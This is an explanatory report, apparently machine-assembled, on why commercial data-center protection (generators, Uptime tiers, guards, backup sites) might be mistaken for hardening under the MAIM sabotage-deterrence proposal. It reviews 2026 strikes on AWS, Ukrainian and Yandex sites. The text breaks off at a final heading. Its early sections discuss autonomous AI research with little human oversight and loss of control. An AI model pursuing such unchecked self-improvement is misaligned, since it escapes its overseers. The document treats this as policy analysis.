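# Commercial Data-Center Resilience Mistaken for Strategic Hardening

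## Why would a rival state care how well a data center is protected?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Suppose a cloud company owns one with diesel generators, a fence, guards, and a duplicate site in another region that holds copies of the same data. The company would explain these as ordinary commercial precautions. Its customers pay for a service that stays up during power failures, the site has to be protected from thieves, and a flood there shouldn't destroy a hospital's records. But an analyst in a rival state who believes the company is training very powerful AI there might conclude that it is preparing to withstand a hostile state. The generators could keep the work going after someone cuts the grid connection, the guards could keep saboteurs out, and the duplicate site could take over after an attack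 on the original.

Everything the analyst can see fits both commercial resilience and strategic hardening, so the two are defined here by their purpose. *Commercial resilience* is protection that an owner buys to keep service running through equipment faults, power cuts, weather, crime and other business risks. *Strategic hardening* is protection meant to keep an AI project running despite sabotage or attack by a rival state, and so to weaken that rival's threat. A diesel generator can serve either purpose. An *indicator* is an observable feature that someone takes as evidence of a hidden purpose. A *false alarm* is a judgment that a site is strategically hardened when its protection is commercial.

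The analyst would be interested only in the minority of data centers that house an *AI training cluster*, a large set of specialized chips linked together to build a single model. Frontier training currently takes "many thousands of advanced chips", according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an eventual international halt to frontier AI. But a training cluster can sit behind the same kind of fence as a bank's servers, and a company can run both on one campus.

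### The argument for mutual sabotage

The idea that a state should worry about the protection of someone else's data center comes mostly from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt.

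In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suppose that one state alone obtains superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state could develop and deploy new weapons faster than anyone else, possibly including weapons that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Countries tolerate most military gaps, but Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could not tolerate this one. They also think promises wouldn't help. An American assurance of peaceful use, for example, would not reassure Russia.

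*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that even a lead of a few months could matter because of "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors with very little human oversight. A country that got there first could pull away from rivals who had been just behind it. It could also lose control of what it built, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. So a state might have reason to fear a rival's project even if it trusted the rival's intentions.

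A government that accepts all that would rather break the rival's project than wait for it to finish, and Hendrycks and Khoja think capable states have the means. They describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax and the supply chain for the best chips as fragile. Frontier training also needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in sites so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Governments could begin preparing without a new doctrine, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and planning to disrupt it.

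The possible attacks form an *escalation ladder*, a sequence of steps from mild to severe. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), lists the rungs as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks, and then wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. In his view, a ladder gives the target a chance to back down before the next rung, and it lets an attacker who doubts that the milder methods work try them before doing anything worse. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the early steps also signal growing discomfort when talking has failed. They propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, the activity that should trigger sabotage.

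This threat works only if sabotage can stop the project. Abecassis draws on deterrence theory's standard distinction between denial and punishment. A state deters by denial when it threatens to make an unwanted act fail, and by punishment when it threatens so much harm elsewhere that the act wouldn't be worthwhile even if it succeeded. Nuclear deterrence is mainly punishment, and protecting a country's data centers doesn't protect its cities. MAIM, at least on its lower rungs, is denial. Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and say that it doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. Anything that makes sabotage less likely to succeed therefore directly weakens the threat.

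Suppose a state expects to gain *G* by finishing its project, trying costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. If the state weighs only these, it goes ahead when (1 − *s*)*G* is greater than *C*, so sabotage deters it only if *s* is at least 1 − *C*/*G*. If finishing is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to work at least 90 percent of the time, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, at least 99 percent. The model is crude (it leaves out delay, partial damage and the fear of a wider war) and the percentages are only illustrative. But in the MAIM argument the prize is close to total, so *G* is enormous, and even a modest improvement in protection could lower *s* enough that sabotage no longer deters. A government that reasons this way has grounds to watch a rival's fences and generators closely.

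A rival state may also have little else to watch. Abecassis doubts that a foreign government could monitor a red line like automated AI research from a distance, because the important activity happens in software and capabilities improve in small steps. Buildings are much easier to observe. Analysts who cannot see the research might naturally give extra weight to a data center's physical protection, though this is an inference and nobody has documented it.

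### Missile defense and the proposal not to fortify

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare an AI project with a protected training cluster to a country under a missile shield. A country with a good shield could strike first and expect to survive retaliation, so a rival that saw the shield going up would want to build more missiles or act before it was finished. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against nuclear missiles, agreeing to stay exposed so that neither would face that pressure. Barnett and Scher cite the same treaty as an example of the effort that went into keeping nuclear deterrence stable.

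The logic of missile defense applies reasonably well to data centers, but it is hard to use in practice. Missile defenses had no ordinary commercial market, so a rival could infer a good deal about their purpose from their presence. Generators, guards and duplicate sites are weaker evidence of a strategic purpose because they have a very large commercial market, including businesses that need to keep payroll systems running.

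The 2025 paper warns that rumors of hardening could be enough on their own to cause fear, and it recommends that states agree not to fortify their AI projects. The warning applies to false alarms because a rumor can start without a fortified site. One might start, for example, when someone who doesn't know what generator halls normally look like passes along a construction permit for an unusually large one.

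When Hendrycks and Khoja returned to the subject in September 2025, they listed among MAIM's recommendations avoiding hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". That wording makes the rival's perception the test, and a company with purely commercial motives could fail it without knowing it was being judged. Elsewhere in the essay they describe a narrower case that would amply confirm belligerent intent, in which a state hardens its AI development, dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, and keeps going after its rivals have begun to escalate. A fence alone falls far short of that description, which seems to depend largely on the refusal to talk. But a frightened government might not wait for the other elements to appear.

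They also see an advantage for the deterring side in making a rival pay for hardening, because money spent on protection can't be spent on research. The analyst therefore has another reason to take heavy spending on protection as a sign of determination, even though commercial operators routinely spend heavily on it.

An agreement not to fortify data centers has to distinguish fortification from ordinary protection, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not do so. Barnett and Scher come closest, asking whether an international agreement could prohibit data centers on submarines or in bunkers, but they leave the question open, as one of about 400 in their agenda. Those are unusual places for a server, but spare generators and second sites are common, and it is hard to see how a treaty could ban either without banning the modern cloud business.

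Banning all protection would defeat the purpose anyway. Barnett and Scher point out that a regime of mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI models away from non-state actors, yet weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Guards who can stop a criminal gang will also somewhat hinder a foreign agent. Barnett and Scher ask how to expose AI development to sabotage "by the right actors" but don't claim to know the answer.

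Protection against espionage can also be mistaken for strategic hardening. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's news story for *TIME*, covers a report that describes all of the new American AI data centers as open to Chinese spying. An owner who took that seriously would add guards, screening and stricter access rules to keep secrets in. These measures are meant to prevent theft, so they are not strategic hardening as defined above, even though the feared thief is a state. From outside, though, the site would look better defended. It would also be harder to see into, and Barnett and Scher's main worry about a sabotage regime is that it stays stable only while states can see into each other's projects.

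One of MAIM's own stabilizing measures could be misread in a similar way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to place AI infrastructure far from population centers so that an attack would put fewer civilians at risk. An observer who didn't know the reason might think a company was moving its most valuable computers to an isolated place to make them easier to guard.

### A proposal, not a policy

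MAIM remains contested. Abecassis considers its red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same monitoring problem. Wildeford rejects the scheme more broadly in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the dangers their critics describe come from the race itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a working version might not last, because better chips and algorithms would keep changing what states have to police.

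No government appears to have adopted it, and the official talks between Washington and Beijing are about other things. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also hoped to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*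 adds that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. None of these accounts mentions terms on sabotage or on fortifying data centers.

American thinking about intervention also looks unsettled, at least in public. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on a Chinese push for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. The exercise would explore when and how American officials might step in to block the effort, and the recommendation to hold it suggests that these questions don't yet have a known answer.

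The lack of official adoption matters more for some parts of MAIM than for others. The agreement not to fortify is a recommendation and has no effect until states accept it. The threat of sabotage is also a prediction, because Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would prepare to disrupt a rival's project even if no one had written the strategy down. If they are right, some government could already be treating data-center protection as an indicator, without a treaty defining what counts. Analysts could still misread a site if the prediction is wrong, but the mistake would matter less.

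No published study appears to have tested whether analysts or officials confuse commercial resilience with strategic hardening. An experiment could show analysts descriptions of ordinary and fortified sites and count their errors. Without such a test, the risk of confusion is an inference from what commercial sites contain, what MAIM's supporters say about hardening, and how states have judged other kinds of facility.

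## What protection does an ordinary commercial data center have, and why?

Servers stop almost as soon as they lose power, so much of the protection at a commercial data center is electrical. Power problems are also the most common cause of damaging outages. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, report that 45 percent of 96 operators blamed power for their latest one. All three work for Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators. Uptime earns money from owners who worry about outages, but its surveys cover hundreds of operators.

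### From a grid fault to the generators

A grid failure often starts with a short circuit on a transmission line, which makes the voltage at the data center sag. The *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS) reacts first, electronically switching the servers to a bank of batteries. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a 2025 document from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes this switch as instantaneous. After a brief fault, the grid voltage typically recovers within milliseconds, the UPS returns the servers to grid power, and users notice nothing. Some sites use large UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others spread many small ones of 3 or 4 kilowatts among the racks.

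If the voltage stays down, the site starts its diesel generators, and the batteries only have to last until those are running. ABB, a maker of electrical equipment, says the batteries last between 2 and 10 minutes, depending on the size of the bank. Once the generators are running, transfer switches move the building from the grid to the generators, which power the UPS and, through it, the servers. The cooling equipment has to restart too, because servers soon overheat without it. Some sites replace the batteries with a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts and takes over.

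After that, the site can run for as long as it has fuel. ABB says this is usually 24 to 72 hours and that a high-priority delivery contract can extend it. According to Mission Critical Magazine, Uptime requires only 12 hours of fuel at full load at every level of its rating system, a minimum that a committee of 29 data center owners voted for. Deliveries can fail during the same outage that makes them necessary. Uptime Institute's *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026) reports that Airbus's data center in Madrid ran critically short of diesel during the 2025 Spanish blackout because so many customers wanted it at once.

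When many data centers switch to backup power at once, the grid suddenly loses demand. On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrestor short-circuited a 230-kilovolt line in an area full of data centers. Equipment on the line repeatedly tried to restore it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Some data centers are set to count such dips, and NERC found that these typically disconnect from the grid after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand moved to backup power together. That demand didn't return to the grid for hours, partly because staff have to reconnect such sites by hand.

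A larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which runs the grid there, says 2,970 megawatts of data centers disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, while Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives roughly 3,000, which may count only the first wave. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, complained that the sites are too sensitive and disconnect too early. The sensitivity makes sense for owners because, according to Power Magazine, switching to batteries costs them nothing, while losing power to a rack is extremely costly.

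The backup chain is not especially dependable. Donnellan and colleagues find that UPS failures are the most common cause of power-related outages, followed by failures of transfer switches and generators. Owners buy spare equipment to guard against these failures.

### Spare units and the four tiers

Engineers describe *redundancy*, or spare capacity, in terms of N, the number of units a site needs at full load. If a site needs four generators, an N+1 design has five and a 2N design has two complete sets of four. Suppose, for illustration, that each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts and that the failures are independent. A site with exactly four would have too few working generators in about 1 grid failure out of 25. A fifth generator reduces that to about 1 in 1,000.

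Two separate sets of four generators, neither able to help the other, would fail together about once in 640 attempts. That is slightly worse than having a single spare, and it costs far more. The second set is still useful because it has its own cables and switchboards, so technicians can shut down one side while the other carries the servers. These odds also assume that generators fail independently, which is optimistic. Contaminated fuel could stop every generator on the site. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, a single event that disables several supposedly independent systems.

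The best-known ranking of these designs is Uptime's tier system, which dates from the mid-1990s. Each tier includes everything in the tiers below it, and Uptime Institute (2021) describes the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Uptime's name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| I | Basic Capacity | A dedicated space for servers, a UPS, cooling that runs outside office hours, and a generator |
| II | Redundant Capacity | Spare power and cooling equipment, such as UPS modules, pumps and generators |
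| III | Concurrently Maintainable | A second path for power and cooling, so that staff can service any component without stopping the servers |
| IV | Fault Tolerant | Protection against unplanned faults, so that a failed component or a broken path doesn't affect the servers |

A Tier II site can have plenty of spare generators and still depend on one set of cables. DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications* points out that a fault in that single path can bring down the whole site.

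A data center's tier depends on whether the site keeps running when someone switches off a given part, not on how many spares it has. Uptime Institute's *Tier Myths and Misconceptions* says that N+1, N+2 and similar labels do not determine the tier, although people in the industry often talk as if they did. For example, training slides from Uptime Institute (2020) put "N+1" beside Tier III, and Power Magazine says that a Tier III site should have an N+1 UPS.

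The same document gives no credit for extra connections to the public grid. The generators must be able to power the servers indefinitely, even though the site will use grid power for most of its life. Even an ordinary commercial owner, such as one storing a hospital's records, must therefore build a site that can run without the grid to get a Tier III certificate.

Many vendors attach an availability percentage to each tier. HPE's *Data Center Tiers*, for example, gives Tier 4 an expected uptime of 99.995 percent, or 26.3 minutes of downtime a year. The Uptime Institute stopped doing this in 2009, when it removed all references to expected yearly downtime, reasoning that how people run a site can matter as much as its design. Its later figures fit that explanation. In its 2026 resiliency survey, 92 percent of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant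 outages. Uptime also says that builders execute more than 85 percent of data center designs incorrectly, though it sells the inspections that find such mistakes.

Owners pick a tier according to what an interruption would cost them. Uptime lists banks, insurers and some governments among the buyers of Tier IV, and health care among those who need Tier III. It also warns that companies can overinvest in reliability for services that don't need it.

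### Fences, guards and bunkers

The tier system covers power and cooling and leaves security to the owner, so even a Tier IV data center can be certified without a fence. Owners still buy a good deal of security. Uptime lists reinforced fencing, guard houses, video surveillance, biometric readers and bollards (posts that stop vehicles) among the industry's best practices. It also lists "hiding in plain sight" and mantraps, which are small lobbies where one door must close before the next opens. Uptime says these measures are meant to reduce the risk from curiosity, mischief, crime and accidents. A bank will typically spend more on security than a university.

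Two other standards do cover security. TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association in the United States, includes it alongside power, cooling and cabling. The European series EN 50600 has a separate part on security systems, which sorts spaces into protection classes so that fewer people have access to the spaces nearer the servers. A visitor admitted at the gate and the reception desk might still not be allowed into a server hall.

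Some commercial security measures sound military. John Bekisz of Guidepost, a security consultancy, told Jones (2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*) that data centers use blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry, along with the usual cameras and vehicle barriers. He said operators have long worried about terrorists with car bombs or smuggled explosives, but missiles had not been the top priority. These measures still count as commercial resilience because they address terrorism rather than a rival state trying to stop an AI project, though they are harder to distinguish from strategic hardening than a spare generator is.

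Security also protects what the servers hold. Donnellan and colleagues report that, for three years running, data security has been the main reason operators hesitate to put their most critical work in the public cloud, so a cloud company that looks careless risks losing business. AI developers also worry about theft, because a trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets the product of an enormously expensive training run without paying for it. That risk alone justifies locks, staff screening and access logs.

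A few companies put their servers in bunkers. Bahnhof, a Swedish internet provider, has run a data center called Pionen in a former civil-defense bunker under Stockholm since 2008, and it publicizes the setting. Jones reports that some firms have recently begun building new underground sites hardened against nuclear attack. Larry Hall, whose Kansas company Survival Condo deals in bunkers, told her that these cost more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice the price of building above ground, and take over three years to build. An old bunker can be much cheaper. The least expensive site Hall's firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot, which by his figures is less than a new building above ground would cost. Most of his clients want something smaller than a typical data center, and few operators are going underground.

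### Copies at other sites

Cloud companies divide their sites into regions, and most regions into *availability zones*, which have separate power and networking but are close enough to work together. A bank's database might run in two zones at once. When a customer makes a payment, the database reports success only after both zones have stored the record, so the record survives if a fire then destroys one of them.

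Distance makes this harder. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a confirmation from 50 kilometers away takes at least half a millisecond, and one from 4,000 kilometers away takes at least 40. A 40-millisecond delay on every entry is too slow for a busy database. Owners therefore commonly let a distant copy run slightly behind and accept that they could lose the latest records in a region-wide disaster.

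Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that duplicating data in different regions is the cheapest way to protect it. Keeping the second copy nearby costs less, he said, but he recommends paying for a distant one. The South Korean government learned the value of copies in 2025, when a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government computing site. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

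Copying doesn't protect against every kind of failure. Later that year, a software defect at Amazon Web Services spread incorrect network records and caused failures in services that depended on those records, without any physical damage. Uptime adds that running across several sites makes software more complicated and networking more expensive.

### What owners get for the money

In Uptime's 2025 survey, 57 percent of respondents said their most recent major outage had cost over $100,000, and one in five said it had cost over $1 million. Part of the cost comes from *service level agreements*, contracts in which the operator promises a level of availability and pays a penalty for missing it. The rest includes repairs, lost sales and lost customers. In late 2025, a procedural error during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data center interrupted trading at CME, the Chicago exchange group,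 for 11 hours.

Insurance covers some of these losses. In the 2026 survey, 18 percent of organizations had insurance against outages at cloud providers, a share that has risen gradually. Governments also press for resilience. Some have designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, and others are planning resilience laws. In some countries, the designation can bring benefits such as priority access to fuel during a large blackout.

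Equinix, one of the largest operators, cites the cost of outages to justify its spending on separate UPS systems on separate power paths, backup generators and regular testing (Langer, 2026, *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026*). An operator would naturally describe its own motives that way, but the prices and penalties independently support this explanation.

### Why some AI training sites buy less backup

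A training run has no customers waiting for an answer. It can also resume from a *checkpoint*, a copy of the partly trained model the system saves to disk at intervals. After a crash, engineers load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since.

Saving more often slows the run but reduces the work lost when something breaks. If a save takes time *c*, failures come every *M* on average, and the system saves every *T*, the fraction of time lost is roughly *c*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*). This is smallest when *T* is the square root of 2*cM*. For illustration, with a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and the average crash wastes less than 10 minutes of computing. A power cut would waste about the same, plus the length of the cut and the time to restart.

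The industry was unsure how far to rely on checkpoints. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes a discussion Uptime held with managers from ten organizations in finance, manufacturing, health care and data center leasing. The managers knew of no accepted framework for setting checkpoint frequency. The summary also warns that losing an entire site could mean losing the model and starting over, which presumably assumes that no usable checkpoint survives elsewhere. The managers agreed that resilience matters more once a trained model is serving users. Judging by the sectors listed, none of them came from an AI laboratory.

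The clearest example of a site with less backup is Microsoft's Fairwater data center near Atlanta. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the company chose the location for its dependable grid power and could therefore do without on-site generation, UPS systems and dual power feeds for its GPUs, the chips that do the training. Microsoft says it did this to cut costs and open the site sooner. The statement covers only the GPUs, so other equipment may well have backup. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the site cost $24.1 billion and says that it probably provides training compute for OpenAI. One of the world's most valuable AI sites thus seems to have less backup power for its main chips than a Tier I data center has for its servers.

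A rough calculation suggests why that could be sensible. Spread over five years, $24.1 billion comes to about $550,000 an hour. Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, or about half a million dollars' worth of idle equipment. At 99.9 percent, the downtime would be almost nine hours and the waste nearly $5 million. Uptime says that full backup for a campus above 100 megawatts often costs tens of millions of dollars to install, and the owner then has to test, maintain and fuel it. If the grid is as reliable as Microsoft says, generators would be hard to justify. At 99.9 percent, the decision would be closer. A payments company facing nine hours of downtime would have a stronger reason to buy them.

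Most builders will probably not follow Microsoft's example. In the February 2026 article, Andy Lawrence of Uptime concedes that reliability has not been a high priority in the race to train the best models, but he expects most new sites to keep their backup because they will have to handle a mixture of work and their customers will still want guarantees. He also cites Applied Digital, which used to host cryptocurrency miners and now builds AI data centers. Prolonged outages there in early 2024 cost more than $60 million in lost production. By May, Donnellan and colleagues saw signs that large training sites were moving toward Tier III. They also note that faulty components already force the largest runs to stop and restart repeatedly, and that this becomes a bigger problem as runs grow.

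Training also uses second sites differently from cloud computing. Lawrence calls spreading a run across sites for resilience a "non-starter" with current model designs, because the chips have to exchange data with very little delay. Microsoft does connect its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites supporting a single job. This doesn't contradict Lawrence, because Microsoft links the sites to get more power and space than one location can supply. *Dispersal*, as protection against sabotage, means spreading computing over several sites so that the loss of one doesn't stop the work. If a job needs both sites to run at full size, the second is not a spare, although if one were lost, the other might be able to continue from a checkpoint at a slower pace.

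### Power plants on site

Unlike Microsoft, other AI developers have built their own power plants. *On-site generation* supplies a data center in normal operation, whereas backup generators mostly stand idle. The main commercial reason appears to be speed. Donnellan and colleagues list delays in connecting to the grid among the industry's growing constraints and describe a worldwide shortage of transformers and switchgear. By the same arithmetic as before, a campus as expensive as Fairwater Atlanta loses about $400 million in value for each month it is finished but has no power. A developer would try to avoid buying the chips that early, but it would still fall a month behind its competitors. Gas turbines that are available now can therefore be worth a high price.

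Once an owner has its own power plant, redundancy becomes relatively cheap. Lawrence argues that adding one more unit to a plant in constant use will probably cost proportionately less than maintaining a full set of backup generators that rarely run. The owner can also sell some of the spare capacity to the grid. An AI site may therefore have its own power supply and a spare turbine because the local utility was slow and the extra unit paid for itself.

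A data center with its own power plant may still lack reliable power. Donnellan and colleagues say that large on-site plants are too new for anyone to know how resilient they will be, especially when data center owners, rather than power companies, run them. The power that AI chips draw can swing sharply from moment to moment, which puts heavy strain on generating equipment. Several people in the industry told Fortune that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centers and that gas turbines had cracked at Colossus, the Memphis computing site of Elon Musk's company xAI (*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, 2026).

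## Does that protection stop an attack, and what have operators added since the strikes of 2026?

Spare equipment protects a data center because most breakdowns are independent. A clogged filter in one generator doesn't make the generator beside it more likely to fail. Owners also design their buildings so that one event rarely disables both the equipment and its spare, but an attacker who wants to stop the site will look for a way to produce this kind of common-cause failure.

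### How shared failures cancel a spare

Suppose a building has two power paths, each of which can carry all the servers and is down 0.1 percent of the time. With only one path, the servers would lose power for almost nine hours a year. If the two paths fail independently, both are down for 0.1 percent of 0.1 percent of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

If 5 percent of the failures have a shared cause, such as a fire in a room that both sets of cables pass through, both paths are down for about 27 minutes a year, some 50 times the figure for independent paths. Shared failures account for about 26 minutes of this, and coincidences add about 28 seconds. The fraction of the year that both paths are down is *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)², where *p* is the fraction of time each path is down and *β* is the share of failures with a shared cause. If every failure has a shared cause, *β* is 1, the second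 path adds nothing, and the servers are again without power for almost nine hours a year.

Adding more spares hardly helps. With a third path, all the paths would very rarely fail together by coincidence, but a shared cause that disabled all three would still account for the same 26 minutes of downtime. Keeping the paths apart helps more because it lowers *β*, which owners can estimate from records of past faults. Those records are a poor guide to an attack, because an attacker chooses the cause of the failure. The calculation also assumes that technicians can repair a failed path within hours, but a missile strike may leave nothing to repair.

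Commercial standards mostly don't address attacks. Even Tier IV, the highest level of Uptime's system, covers only a failed component or a broken path. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker, who wrote about the strikes of 2026 for *Scientific American*, that most security standards in the industry are about restricting physical access. Those restrictions don't stop a drone from hitting the building.

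### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires.

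Emergency crews at one of the UAE sites reportedly switched off both the main power and the generators to contain a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. The fire was therefore a common cause of losing both supplies, even though the generators may have been in working order.

Copies in nearby buildings were vulnerable too. AWS's Bahrain region lost one availability zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes AWS as admitting that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". On September 15, AWS said it could not recover anything customers had kept only in Bahrain. In the UAE, it gave up on recovering data held only in one of the three zones and was still working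 on the other two.

Moving to distant regions protected AWS customers in Bahrain. AWS began advising the move after the first zone failed, and most customers had moved before the second failed. Some later rebuilt their systems from backups. But customers had about a month to move, and any without a distant copy would have needed that time. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping copies elsewhere before an attack and weaker evidence for planning to make them once one has begun.

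About a month after the first strikes on Amazon, another strike damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write for the Modern War Institute.

### MiroHost and other companies in Kyiv

On September 23, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center that housed servers for MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. Stokel-Walker reports that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian servers. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said the company had to roughly double its computing capacity to prepare for an attack.

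The number may be low largely because of where the customers already were. Just after the strike, Olshansky said that about 95 percent of them operate outside Ukraine and that their services were running normally, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Росія знищила ще один датацентр у Києві*. (Delo.ua's *Росія знищила український дата-центр із потужностями MiroHost* gives the figure as about 90 percent, citing the same interview.) If most customers never relied on the Kyiv servers, the strike is little evidence of how well MiroHost can switch from one site to another. The company could not say at the time when its Ukrainian service would return.

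The attack also destroyed some of the equipment of Cityhost, another hosting company, which began restoring copies on servers abroad. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two strikes on office buildings that house data centers. On September 25, a drone hit the building with Datagroup's data center, and the company said that all its services kept running from backup sites. A strike the next day forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, which interrupted broadcasts by several television channels. The different outcomes suggest that backup sites helped Datagroup, although the two buildings may not have been equally damaged.

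Ballistic missiles struck Datagroup's site again on October 18–19 and destroyed it. The company moved its services to backup sites, according to Mediasat's *Russian ballistic missiles destroy Datagroup’s Kyiv data center* (2026), but it did not say whether customers lost service during the move. Omega Telecom's Kyiv data center had shut down earlier that month after Russian strikes.

### Yandex

The Russian technology company Yandex runs search, taxis, payments, deliveries and a public cloud from five data centers, four of them in Russia. Ukrainian drones hit three of those four: Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Sasovo shut down completely and Kaluga partly, according to UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*. Vladimir then shut down completely too. The outages also disrupted banks, grocery chains and online marketplaces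 that depended on Yandex's infrastructure.

The company's cloud also has availability zones, but the attacks overwhelmed some of them at the same time. *Сбой Yandex Cloud 11 октября 2026 года* (electrikman.ru, 2026), a small site's summary of Yandex's status page, lists two zones as unavailable on October 11 and computing as still available in two others. A customer who had paid for redundancy by placing servers in both failed zones still lost service.

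Two Yandex products show how much depends on who is responsible for copying the data. Yandex Disk, which stores people's photographs and documents, kept copies of each file at different sites. It could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible, although rebuilding the storage racks and repairing damaged fragments took weeks. By November 30, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the data and had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

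Yandex Cloud had left customers to make their own backups. Expert's *«Яндекс» заявил о невозможности восстановить часть данных в Yandex Cloud* reports that the company permanently lost 2.84 percent of their data, which it attributed to badly damaged equipment and the lack of backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. These figures come from Yandex, which has an interest in reassuring people but is unlikely to have invented the loss.

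The attacks also reached machines that train AI. Yandex ran three supercomputers independently, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, but both sites shut down completely, so all three presumably stopped. Yandex says that none were damaged and that it is setting them up at new sites, but it has given no date for restarting them (CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026)). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Martin wrote that the strikes would probably set back Russian AI because Russia cannot easily replace the American chips in its data centers. If Yandex's account is right, the result was less severe than he expected, because the company lost time but no chips.

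Copies abroad could have helped Yandex, but Russia is badly placed to use them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*, much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on AWS and can move to another country, while Russia has cut itself off from Western services and has few allies with spare computing capacity. Drones also hit other Russian operators that month. On October 14, one struck a data center that Sberbank was building in Balakovo. Another hit a VK data center in the Leningrad region on the night of October 18, but the social media company said its services kept running normally.

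### Why the attackers struck

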